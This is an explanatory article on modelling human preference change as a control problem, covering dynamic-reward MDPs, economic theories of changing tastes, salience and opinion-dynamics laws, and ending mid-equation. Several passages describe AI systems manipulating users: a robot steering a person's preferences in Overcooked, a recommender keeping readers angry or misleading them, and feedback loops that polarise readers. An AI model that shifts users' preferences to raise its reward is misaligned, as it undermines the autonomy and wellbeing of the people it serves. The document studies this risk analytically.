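# Modelling human preference change as a control problem

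## What it means to treat preferences as part of a controlled system

Control models of preference change are mathematical models in which a person's preferences can change over time, partly in response to what an AI system does. They belong to research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people want, and they borrow their methods from control engineering. "Control" here means choosing the inputs to something that changes over time, as a thermostat does with a heater, rather than keeping an AI in check. The models matter most for products that people use day after day, such as recommender systems and chatbots, because these can affect both a user's circumstances and the standards by which the user judges those circumstances.

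### The parts of a control problem

The state of a heated room is everything about it at a given moment that affects what happens next. This includes the temperature of the walls as well as the air, since cold walls will soon cool the air. The input is whatever the controller sets, such as the power of the heater. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, from the present state and the input. The observation is what the controller can measure, which is usually less than the full state. For example, a thermometer on a shelf measures the temperature of the air but not of the walls.

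The designer also needs an objective, the quantity to make as large or as small as possible. For the room, it might be the gap between the actual temperature and 20 degrees, plus a penalty for fuel use, added up over a day. The horizon is the number of future steps the objective counts. A policy is a rule for choosing the input in each situation, and solving the problem means finding the policy that scores best on the objective. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and inputs. A timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning is also a policy, but it ignores the temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by switching the heater according to the temperature, which the heater in turn changes.

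Most AI work uses a version of this called the Markov decision process, or MDP. The standard definition, from which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out, has four parts. There is a set of states S and a set of actions A. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the system takes action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores that step with a number. The goal is a policy that maximises the expected value of

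R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

with one term for each step up to the horizon. Actions are the engineer's inputs, the transition function is the law of change, and the expected sum of rewards is the objective.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it seems, because the modeller can include any relevant history in the state. For example, if a room's walls still hold last night's heat, air temperature alone is not Markov, but air and wall temperature together may be.

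### What a fixed reward leaves out

When an MDP models an agent serving a person, the reward function R represents what the person wants. R does not change over time, so the same event gets the same score today and in a year, whatever has happened to the person in between. Actions can change the states that R scores, but not R itself.

Treating the target temperature as fixed usually causes no problems for a heater. But suppose the people in the room get used to whatever temperature they live in, so that 18 degrees feels right to them after a cool winter. A controller whose objective is to minimise complaints can then succeed either by warming the room to the temperature people prefer or by cooling it slowly until they prefer a lower one. A model with a fixed target of 20 degrees includes only the first option.

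Carroll and colleagues argue that existing alignment techniques generally model human preferences as one static reward function and train the system to maximise it. In their example, Alice, for health reasons, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. With a single reward function, the modeller has to treat one request as what Alice really wants and the other as a mistake, although she may have meant both.

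A system that learns by trial and error from people's reactions can exploit changes in their preferences even when the model omits preference change. It needs no explicit representation of preferences, because how users change is a regularity in its environment, and it will learn that regularity if doing so raises the reward.

The obvious fix is to include the person's evaluative state in the model's state, alongside the world state. The evaluative state, written θ, is whatever in a person at a given time determines how they would rate outcomes and actions. The world state consists of the facts outside the person's evaluations that matter to the task. The law of change then describes how both change. With a single reward function that takes θ as an argument, the model is formally an ordinary MDP again. This works well for predicting behaviour but, as Carroll and colleagues point out, it does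 not settle what the system should do. A person can rate the same event differently under two values of θ, and somebody still has to decide which rating to count in the total reward.

### A reader and a recommender

A small example illustrates most of these ideas. An app recommends articles to one reader on a public question, where opinions lie on a line between two poles. The reader's position is x. Each day the app picks an article whose stance is a point u on the same line. Reading the article moves x a little, and x determines which articles the reader will enjoy next.

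In the vocabulary above, x is the reader's evaluative state, u is the input, and the rule by which reading moves x is the law of change. The app does not observe x, only clicks, reading time and perhaps a rating. It uses these to pick the next article, which moves x again, so the app and the reader form a closed loop. The app's objective might be the reader's total enjoyment over some number of future articles. The difficulty is that choosing u to please the reader today also affects what will please the reader tomorrow.

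The example is crude because x can change by the same amount whether a good argument persuades someone or repetition wears them down.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists met the problem first, but for a long time most of them declined to work on it. Standard theory takes preferences as fixed and determined outside the economy. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) surveys the defences of this assumption. Milton Friedman appealed to a division of labour in which psychologists study how wants form and economists trace the consequences. Robert Michael and Gary Becker complained in 1973 that, without a theory of how preferences form, "tastes changed" can explain any observation and so adds nothing. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker took the position that tastes are stable and much the same from person to person.

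Michael and Becker's complaint still applies. A modeller can't predict anything from the claim that the reader's position moves without specifying how it moves. Jacobs adds that the dispute is partly about definitions, since one can nearly always find some factor that changed along with the behaviour, add it to the utility function, and call the enlarged function stable. Putting θ into the state does the same thing.

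*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) gives a deeper reason for the economists' reluctance. Economists judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the economy also shapes those preferences, this is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. Grading an AI system by its users' satisfaction raises a similar problem, because the system can also shape what they want.

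A few economists had nonetheless begun to write about changing tastes by the early 1950s. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) gave an early example in which only the passage of time changes preferences. It studied a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over the future and weights each date by its distance from the present. In an invented example, the weights are 1 for this year, 0.5 for next year and 0.4 for the year after, and satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, so the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights. In 1956, with 19 units in hand, the consumer plans to use 10, then 5, then 4. A year later 9 units remain, but 1957 now has weight 1 and 1958 has 0.5, so the consumer switches from the planned 5 and 4 to 6 and 3, although nothing unexpected has happened.

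Strotz proved that people's later choices match their plans only if the weight they give to future satisfaction shrinks by the same proportion with each further year of delay. People who foresee that they will depart from their plans can bind themselves in advance or choose only plans that they will actually carry out. He doubted that it was clearly meaningful to ask what is best for such a person, because the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals" and comparing their interests is as hard as comparing those of different people. In his basic model, though, the consumer's standard for judging plans changes with the passage of time and is unaffected by what the consumer buys.

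In von Weizsäcker (1971), *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, tastes depend on what the consumer bought in the previous period. He worked with two goods and proposed a long-run utility function to rank baskets of them. One basket ranks above another if the consumer can move from the second to the first through a series of steps that each feel like an improvement at the time. He expected the result to hold for more than two goods. Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, gave a counterexample and showed that, for the class of demand functions he studied, such a function exists only in a special case.

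Pollak also objected to using the function to measure welfare even where it exists, and this objection matters more for AI. Albert and Hahnel quote his example in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*. A nonsmoker would rather not smoke than smoke three packs a day, but would prefer half a pack to none. Once used to half a pack, the same person prefers a full pack, and so on up to three. Each step was an improvement by the person's tastes at the time, but the nonsmoker would have refused the final result. Pollak thought the sequence showed only that the smoker had failed to understand how habits form. A recommender could similarly lead a reader, through a series of articles they find agreeable, to a position they would once have rejected.

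Two years later, in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis*, Pollak (1978) distinguished conditional from unconditional preferences, a distinction that applies here almost unchanged. Conditional preferences rank a person's options given certain "state variables", such as past consumption or what other people consume. Unconditional preferences rank the state variables as well. Welfare judgements need unconditional preferences, but market behaviour reveals only conditional ones. Similarly, the reader's clicks give information about which articles they like in their current state, but not about which state they would prefer to be in. According to a classic theorem, competitive markets give people what they want, within the limits of resources and other people's wants. Pollak pointed out that if tastes are malleable enough, this theorem may be a corollary of the fact that "people come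 to want what they get".

By von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, the economics looks very like control theory. He argues that welfare economics is impossible if preferences may change in any way whatever, and that it needs "laws of motion" for them. The law he adopts, with c for the basket of goods consumed, is

dq/dt = Qc − αq

Here q is a list of numbers that summarizes how past consumption has shaped the person's tastes, Q sets how strongly each good affects each of those numbers, and α is the rate at which the effect of past consumption fades. If consumption c stays constant, q settles at Qc/α. In control engineering terms, this is a linear system with state q and input c.

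He later proved, under some technical conditions, that if having a thing makes people rate it more highly against the alternatives, then no series of changes that each feel like an improvement can lead back to the starting point. This does not answer Pollak's objection, because the smoker in Pollak's example does not end up back at the start.

In this work, the consumer usually chooses the input. Albert and Hahnel distinguish people who form habits without noticing from people who deliberately shape their own tastes. Economists still study the deliberate case. Hayashi (2025) models people who have preferences about their preferences and invest in changing their patience and tastes. Von Weizsäcker had already listed advertising among the influences on taste in 1971, so earlier work did not entirely ignore outside influence. With an AI system, the person supplies the tastes, but the system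 chooses the input and may plan many steps ahead while the person considers each article as it comes.

The idea took hold in AI between about 2020 and 2022, in work on recommender systems. Micah Carroll and co-authors, among others, argued that a system built only to satisfy people's future preferences will push people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues introduced the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), a decision model in which the reward function can change and the AI can influence it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) go furthest in *Constructive Alignment*, where they frame alignment itself as a problem of controlling how people's preferences change over time.

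### The order of the modelling steps

Building such a model takes a series of decisions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The modeller first chooses the evaluative state, deciding whether the single number x is enough to describe the reader or whether beliefs, moods and longer commitments need their own variables. The modeller then specifies the law of change, which in the reader's case covers how far an article moves x and whether x drifts back when the reading stops. Because the app never observes x, the modeller must infer both x and the law from clicks and ratings, and then check the law against experiments in which researchers measure what happens to people's views.

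The modeller then chooses an objective, including whether it uses the ratings of the reader as they are today, as they will be next year, or some mixture. The next step is to check whether the objective contains an influence incentive, meaning that every policy optimal for it changes how the reader's evaluations develop, compared with a baseline policy such as recommending nothing. If it does, the modeller can limit how far the app may move the reader from that baseline. A limit alone treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so the modeller also needs a way to judge which changes are acceptable. Finally, the modeller solves for a policy and checks that the app and the reader, each responding to the other, settle down instead of moving to one end of the line.

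## Deciding what belongs in the evaluative state

In the recommender example, the evaluative state is a single number, the reader's position x. One number is too little for most real products, so the modeller has to decide which facts about a person go into θ, which go into the world state and which to leave out. This decision matters because any change in θ counts as a change in the person's evaluations.

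### Two formalisms

Carroll and colleagues define a DR-MDP as a list of five things, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of world states and A the set of actions, as in an ordinary MDP. Θ is the set of possible evaluative states, restricted to those that at least one policy could bring about. The transition function

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

gives the probability of the next world state and the next evaluative state together. Last comes a family of reward functions R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), one for each θ in Θ.

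In the reader example, θ is x, the action is u, and s might record which articles the app has already shown. Suppose that enjoyment falls with the square of the gap between article and reader, so that the reward is −(u − x)². An article at 0.6 then scores −0.36 with a reader at 0 and −0.01 with the same reader at 0.5. A single reward function that takes θ as an input could give the same scores, and we would still have to choose which rating to use. But writing a family of functions, one for each θ, makes it easier to ask how the reader at 0 would rate what the app shows them once they are at 0.5. People do have views of this kind, since someone who is not being manipulated today can object to a future in which they are manipulated and happy about it.

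Carroll and colleagues give a fuller example based on Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the person likes delivering onions to the pot rather than plates to the counter. The reward for a step is the change in the game score, plus θ if the person delivers an onion, or plus 1 − θ if the person delivers a plate. Carroll and colleagues assume that doing a job makes the person like it more, so θ becomes (1 + θ)/2 after an onion and θ/2 after a plate. A person who starts at 0, caring only about plates, is at 0.5 after one onion and 0.75 after two. The robot cannot change θ directly, but it can stand in front of the plates. The person, who still wants points, then picks up onions instead, and delivering them raises θ.

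Kanwal and Tran divide the state more finely. At each time t their model contains:

- xₜ, the world state, including the person's circumstances (in their notation the reader's position would be part of θ, not x)
- θₜ, the person's preferences, in several layers
- bₜ, the person's beliefs about xₜ
- aₜ, the AI's action
- mₜ, the interaction structure, meaning how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input

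A single rule moves the first three together:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ∼ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

That is, chance picks the next world state, preferences and beliefs, with probabilities that depend on all five current quantities.

The split between a and m is unusual. In the reading app, a is the choice of article. The interaction structure m includes whether the app shows one article or a ranked list, whether the next article opens automatically, and whether the feedback question is "Did you enjoy this?" or "Was this worth your time?" The learned policy chooses a, while designers and institutions choose m. If readers' positions drift, the split lets an investigator ask whether the choice of articles caused the drift or whether the interface would have caused it under any policy. The system can still use m when predicting the effects of its actions.

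This works well for an app with a fixed interface. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose wording both gives the answer and frames it. Kanwal and Tran expect future algorithms to plan over actions and interaction structure jointly, in which case designers would no longer be the only ones setting m.

### Beliefs, moods and breakfast

Carroll and colleagues, mostly for practical reasons, include in θ anything inside the person that affects how they evaluate a step, such as beliefs and emotions. Reward-learning methods infer how a person rates outcomes from their choices or feedback. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art method of this kind would output if it were run on the person now. The output would almost certainly be different if the method were run on the same person 80 years later, and "reward change" in their model means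 only this kind of difference.

The definition identifies something one can compute, but reward-learning methods do not separate what people want from the other things that shape their behaviour. Most of these methods assume that people have full information and are "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Mistakes are then random, and rarer when more is at stake. Such a method infers from clicks on clickbait that people prefer it, and may infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. θ therefore includes biases as well as real wants, so a person who overcomes a bias appears to have changed their preferences.

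The alternative is to look for the person's "true" reward function. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one exists and argue that, even if it does, nobody can discover it. To do so, a modeller would need either a correct account of how every bias distorts feedback or a person whose feedback contains no bias. On the first option, they cite results showing that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases from their behaviour. On the second, the philosopher Roderick Firth held that an ideal judge would have to be omniscient.

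Even so, they think that hunger, satiation and changes of belief should generally not count as reward change. It would be odd to say that someone's preferences have changed because they have just eaten breakfast and do not want another. The classification matters when a designer limits how far a system may influence people. If hunger is part of θ, serving breakfast changes the person's evaluations, so a system instructed not to change them should let people go hungry. If beliefs are part of θ, the system should also avoid telling people true statistics that would change their beliefs.

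Giving beliefs their own variable, as Kanwal and Tran do, helps with the statistic. They cite earlier research which found that mistaken folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting the mistakes changes the preferences. A model with b shows the corrected belief followed by the changed preference, whereas a model without it shows only the changed preference, which could equally have come from nagging. But separating beliefs also brings in a value judgement, because somebody has to decide which beliefs are correct. Carroll and colleagues point out that the objective must then stop the system from raising satisfaction by making beliefs worse, perhaps by scoring events as the person would rate them with correct beliefs.

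Hunger is harder to classify. Kanwal and Tran list it among the things that change preferences, but their world state includes the person's context, so a modeller could put hunger in either state. For many products, it seems sensible to treat states that pass within hours as part of the world and reserve θ for those that last longer. Moods that the system produces are an exception. An app could keep a reader angry for months because angry people read more, and a check on θ would miss this if anger were part of the world state.

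### Layers, scales and memory

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers. Wants are immediate urges for comfort, pleasure or relief. Goals are outcomes that a person acts to achieve, so the person can swap one action for another and keep the goal. Identity covers longer-term commitments about what sort of person to be. Values are abstract orientations such as security, achievement and benevolence. A reader might want celebrity gossip, have the goal of following an election, think of themselves as a well-informed citizen and value fairness. A modeller cannot use a single number to represent the preferences of someone who clicks on the gossip and wishes they hadn't.

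The four layers come from separate lines of research, on subjects such as impatience, goal pursuit, social identity and values across cultures. This research gives good reason to think one layer is too few, but it does not establish that there are exactly four. The formal model does not specify how θ is divided.

Each layer also needs a mathematical form, which can be a utility function, a ranking or a latent vector. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so the modeller can add up ratings over many days, as the usual objective requires. This assumes that ratings made at different times, or by different layers, share a scale. Rankings don't require a shared scale, but there is no obvious way to add them up over time. A latent vector is a list of numbers that an algorithm fits to behaviour or language. It can capture more than a hand-built utility function, but its entries need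 not correspond to anything the person would recognise as a want or a value.

The choice of form determines how to measure conflict between layers. For utilities, Kanwal and Tran suggest putting the layers' ratings on a common scale and taking the distance between them. For rankings, they suggest counting the pairs of options that two layers put in opposite order. Suppose the reader's wants rank gossip first, sport second and a budget analysis third, while their identity ranks the three in reverse. These two layers disagree on all three pairs. If the reader's goals rank sport first, the budget analysis second and gossip third, goals and identity disagree on only one pair.

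The modeller must also decide how much of the past to keep. History can improve predictions, since a fifth article on the same subject is duller than the first. It can also matter for scoring, even where prediction does not need it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any rule that scores whole trajectories, one can build an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. The construction puts the full history into the state and gives the whole score as the reward at the last step, with zero reward before then. This can require a great deal of computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With ten articles to choose from each day, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of recommendations in a 30-day month.

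The evaluative state often doesn't need to include the full history. An objective that scores each day by the reader's current position needs only that position, and one that scores every day by the starting position needs one extra number. Carroll and colleagues leave open the general question of which objectives don't need the full history. For prediction, a common shortcut is to compress the past into a few running totals, as von Weizsäcker did with the numbers q in his law of taste change.

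### A growing liking for music

Stigler and Becker also keep a running total of past consumption, but they do not call it taste. One of their examples is the economist Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. In Stigler and Becker's model, the listener's utility function U(M, Z) never changes, where M is the amount of music appreciation and Z is everything else. The listener produces appreciation from hours of listening and from "music capital" S, the skill and experience built up by past listening. As S grows, each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce, and the listener consumes more of it.

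We can compare this with changing tastes using invented numbers. A person divides ten free hours a week between music and other things. Let M be S times the hours of music, let Z be the remaining hours, and let utility be √M + √Z. For simplicity, the person considers only the current week. When S is 1, utility is highest with five hours of music and five of other things. When S has grown to 4, it is highest with eight hours of music and two of other things.

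Now suppose there is no stock and the taste changes instead. Utility is θ√(hours of music) + √Z, and θ rises from 1 to 2. The best week is again five hours of music with Z = 5 at first, and later eight hours with Z = 2. Because θ equals the square root of S at every stage, the two models always give the same hours, so nobody could tell them apart by counting hours.

The two versions differ in what they imply about the listener's welfare. In Stigler and Becker's version, a single standard applies throughout. The first week scores 4.47 and the later one 7.07, so the listener is better off. In the changing-taste version, the later self also gives the later week 7.07, but the earlier self would give it only 4.24, less than the 4.47 of the week they had. If an app caused the change, it either made the listener better at getting what they always wanted or led them into a routine they would have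 turned down, and the listening data can't show which because they fit both descriptions.

Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. It yields predictions that the explanation "tastes changed" does not. They treat heroin as the reverse of music, because using it runs down the stock and makes later euphoria more costly to produce. Use can still grow as euphoria falls if demand for euphoria responds little to its cost. A tax should therefore have a small effect on addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods and a large effect on the use of beneficially addictive ones.

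A critic in Mises Daily, an online magazine of free-market economics, complains that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence" by relabelling them as changes in capital. The criticism is fair but incomplete. In a control model, the relabelling also matters because a fixed utility function then scores every change in the relabelled variable. Stigler and Becker hold that advertising gives consumers knowledge, "real or fancied", and leaves their tastes unchanged. An advertisement that convinces buyers that a necklace brings prestige increases the prestige they obtain from it, at least in their own minds, whether or not the claim is true. A recommender built on this accounting could raise its score by misleading the reader, and the model would record no preference change.

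In the model in Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?* (2012), a person has a stable ranking of combinations of properties, but only some properties are "motivationally salient" at any moment, meaning that the person forms preferences by them. The person prefers one option to another if its salient properties rank higher. In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When both properties are salient, they prefer a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy, but when only sweetness is salient, they prefer the sweet one. Their preference changes even though they have learned nothing new about the cakes and their underlying ranking is the same.

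On this account, a music listener has always ranked rich harmony above a catchy tune, but at first only catchiness is salient, so they choose the pop song over the string quartet. Once a friend points out the harmony, they choose the quartet. This change can happen in one evening and reverse the next day, whereas music capital builds up slowly. Data on timing could therefore help to distinguish a change in salience from a growth in music capital, though hours of listening alone do not distinguish music capital from a gradual change of taste.

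Dietrich and List argue against treating shifts of salience as ordinary learning about the options. Learning rules possibilities out, so it cannot easily explain someone who keeps switching back and forth. It also cannot explain a recovering alcoholic who stays out of a bar because the temptations of wine would become salient inside. They offer another way to keep preferences stable, by defining them over the options as the person perceives them.

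The model is testable only with some added assumption about salience. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort options into at most eight grades (2³ combinations). Schwarz objects in *Dietrich and List on reasons* that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property count. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, the formal model allows redness to be the property behind a choice of coffee. Dietrich and List leave salience to psychology, and *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) adds to the properties that could count by letting those of the choice situation itself be salient. The idea is still attractive for recommenders, because headlines and layout plausibly change what readers attend to without changing their beliefs or building up any skill.

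### Whether there is a stored preference to model

All these models assume that a person keeps some preference, ranking or stock between choices. Many psychologists doubt this. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviews two decades of evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of reading it off a "master list".

The best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other one. Economists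 repeated the experiment with larger stakes and tighter controls, expecting these reversals to disappear, but mostly still found them. A later study attributed about 90% of reversals to the difference between choosing and pricing. When people set a price, they seem to start from the size of the prize, and so overprice the bet with the larger prize.

This makes it awkward to define the reward function as the output of a learning method. A method that learns from choices and one that learns from prices would rank the two bets in opposite orders for the same person in the same hour. The reader's clicks and star ratings could differ in the same way, and no further fact would determine which of them revealed the real x.

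The most convincing reply accepts the experiments and denies that they show preferences to be constructed all the way down. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, point out that many context effects depend on preferences that people already have. Suppose a shopper is torn between a fast laptop and a light one, and the shop adds a third that is as heavy as the fast one but a little slower. The addition tends to draw choices towards the fast laptop, but only because the shopper already prefers more speed to less. They describe a model by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson that combines the two parts. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with θ, it is

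V(o, C) = v(o) + w·g(o, C)

where v(o) is the lasting value of option o, g(o, C) is the effect of the set of options C in which it appears, and w is the weight of that effect. *Preference construction and preference stability* likewise argues that theories of construction leave room for stable preferences. Simonson, in *Regarding inherent preferences*, goes further and proposes that how much someone will like liquorice is largely settled before they first taste it, although context can hide it.

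In a control model, the lasting part v belongs in θ and the context effect g belongs with the interaction structure m. Kivetz and colleagues allow the lasting part to evolve slowly, which a model of preference change needs. But they concede that it is currently difficult to test whether a particular choice came from a lasting disposition or from the context.

Slovic's review helps show where the reply is likely to hold. He applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers or surgical treatments. He also reports that preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A stored x is therefore more believable for a reader's feelings about a long-running dispute than for their view of a policy they have just heard of. An app supplies plenty of repetition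 but rarely penalises inconsistency.

Kanwal and Tran review evidence that choosing can change preferences. People tend to value an option more after picking it and less after rejecting it, especially when their initial preference was weak. If the app asks an undecided reader which side they favour, answering may change x, so the law of change has to cover the app's questions as well as its articles.

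## Choosing a law for how preferences change

The reader's law of change gives tomorrow's position from today's position and today's article. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes how a modeller can either take this law from the literature, much of which is about how people's opinions respond to each other, or learn it from data. Learning it from data usually still requires guessing the form of the equation. The candidate laws differ on some important points, such as whether people go back to their old views when the system stops pushing them.

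### Two pulls on the reader

Suppose that each day the article pulls the reader a tenth of the way towards its stance u. At the same time an anchor, the position to which the reader returns when outside influence stops, pulls them a tenth of the way back. With the anchor at 0, the law is

next x = x + 0.1(u − x) + 0.1(0 − x)

The reader starts at 0 and the app shows an article at 1 every day. On the first day, x moves to 0.10. On the second, the article adds 0.09 and the anchor subtracts 0.01, so x reaches 0.18. The table shows this reader's position over 30 days, alongside that of a second reader with no anchor term. After day 10, the app instead shows each reader an article at exactly their current position (u = x).

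| Day | Article shown | Reader with anchor | Reader without anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | at 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 5 | at 1 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 10 | at 1 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 20 | at the reader's position | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 30 | at the reader's position | 0.05 | 0.65 |

If the app had kept showing articles at 1, the anchored reader would have approached 0.5 and the other reader would have approached 1. These are fixed points, positions that the law leaves unchanged. At 0.5, the article pulls the anchored reader up by 0.05 and the anchor pulls them down by the same amount.

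A fixed point is stable if a reader returns to it after a small push. The one at 0.5 is stable, since a reader pushed to 0.6 is at 0.58 the next day, and the gap keeps shrinking by a fifth each day. When the app mirrors the anchored reader, the only fixed point is 0, and x falls by a tenth of its value each day. When it mirrors the unanchored reader, every position is a fixed point but none is stable, so the reader stays wherever the last push left them.

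Stability depends on both the policy and the reader. Suppose the app always shows articles 1.5 times as far from the centre as the reader is. The anchored reader's position is then multiplied by 0.95 each day and shrinks towards 0, while the unanchored reader's is multiplied by 1.05 and grows until the app runs out of sufficiently extreme articles.

A position is reachable if some sequence of articles can bring the reader to it. With articles anywhere between −1 and 1, an anchored reader who starts at 0 always stays between −0.5 and 0.5, while the unanchored reader can go almost anywhere on the line. To hold the anchored reader at 0.3, the app must keep showing articles at 0.6, which the reader doesn't much enjoy, whereas it can hold the unanchored reader there with articles at 0.3.

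So influence on the anchored reader is temporary, while influence on the unanchored reader lasts until something else moves them. The app could reverse this influence by showing the unanchored reader articles at 0, which would bring them back by a tenth of the remaining distance each day.

Both terms have some support in psychology. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) argues that models of how recommendations change people should start from known psychological effects, and it turns three of these into equations. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In 1968 C. Goetzinger had someone attend a university course completely covered by a black bag, and the other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. Curmei and colleagues write this effect as the reader's first term, a move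 of a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows. Another is hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to return to a baseline after good or bad events. They write it as the second term, a move of a fixed fraction of the way towards a constant baseline, regardless of what the system shows.

The evidence fits the first term better than the second. Studies of adaptation mostly measure how pleasure fades, for example while someone listens to a song. A person who tires of a song has not necessarily returned to their earlier taste in music, let alone an earlier opinion. The anchor in an opinion model has a different, older justification.

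### What the anchor stands for

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, modelled a group of people who discuss an issue and influence each other. In later notation, person i's next opinion is

next xᵢ = λᵢ(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + …) + (1 − λᵢ)xᵢ(0)

The w's are the weights that person i gives to everyone's current opinion, including their own, and they add up to 1. λᵢ is the person's susceptibility to influence, between 0 and 1, and xᵢ(0) is their starting opinion. The model of the reader is a special case, with the article treated as a second person. The reader's susceptibility is 0.9, and they give a weight of 8/9 to their own current view and 1/9 to the article.

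Earlier models by John French, Frank Harary and Morris DeGroot had no anchor and studied when groups reach consensus. Friedkin and Johnsen's model reduces to these as the anchor's weight goes to zero. With an anchor, people can influence each other indefinitely and still disagree. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives an example with four people whose opinions start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, where the third never listens to anyone. If the other three have no anchor, everyone ends up at 0.6. If each of the other three gives their starting opinion the same weight as their current one (about 0.2 to 0.3), they settle at roughly 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67.

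Proskurnikov and Tempo also describe the law as people minimising discomfort. Each person feels discomfort from disagreeing with others and from leaving their original opinion. Both kinds grow with the square of the distance, and the person moves to the point where the total is lowest. In the 1990 paper, the anchor stands for conditions outside the discussion, such as a person's own characteristics and those of the group, which produce the first opinion and keep acting in every later round. The discomfort description makes the anchor look like loyalty to an old view instead.

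This second reading gives a better reason to expect a return. A reader whose job, family and friends are the same as before will probably drift back once the articles stop. It also suggests that a fixed anchor will mislead when the influence lasts long enough to change those conditions. Suppose the anchor moves 1% of the way towards x each day. If the app keeps showing articles at 1, the anchor is halfway to 1 after about five months and gets there eventually. The limit of 0.5 then disappears. A fixed anchor is reasonable for a model of a few weeks, but over several years it rules out the kind of change that people worry about most.

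According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), a group's opinions settle at values determined by the anchors and weights if at least one person has an anchor and everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) calls people "oblivious" if they have no anchor and no anchored person influences them, even indirectly. The unanchored reader with a mirroring app is oblivious in this sense, because nothing in the loop is tied to a fixed point of view. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) extends the anchored law to many connected users and several related topics.

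Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, put one anchored person together with a learning recommender. Their law is

next x = αx(0) + βx + γu, with α + β + γ = 1

and weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give the reader's law. Articles take only the two extreme positions, −1 and +1. The user clicks with probability ½ + ½xu, so a reader at 0.5 clicks on three quarters of the articles at +1 and a quarter of those at −1. The recommender tracks which position has had the higher share of clicks. It shows that position with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε.

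A reader who starts at 0 has no preference between the two positions, but a few chance clicks early on can lead the recommender to favour one. With ε = 0.05, the reader's expected position then approaches either 0.45 or −0.45. A reader who starts with a mild lean of 0.3 can end up around 0.6 or around −0.3. Readers move in both directions in the simulations, and most finish with more extreme views than they started with.

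Rossi and colleagues also show that clicks and distortion rise together. For a reader anchored at 0, the click rate is about 70% when ε is 0.05, compared with 50% for random recommendations. Raising ε to 0.25 reduces the long-run shift from 0.45 to 0.25, but also lowers the click rate to about 56%. How much distortion accompanies the extra clicks depends only on the user's starting opinion and weights α and γ, so changing the amount of randomness moves the system along a fixed curve.

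In this model, a headline shifts the user's opinion whether or not they click on it. Rossi and colleagues chose this assumption deliberately. Because the user absorbs everything without bias, any bias in the final opinion must come from what the recommender showed. They argue that the assumption is cautious, since a user influenced only by articles they chose to read would end up even more biased.

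### When the effect depends on liking the item

In the laws so far, every article attracts, even one the reader hates. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume "biased assimilation", in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. A user's preferences p and an item q are both lists of numbers, which we can picture as arrows of length 1. The user's liking for the item, p·q, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After the user sees the item,

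next p = p + η(p·q)q

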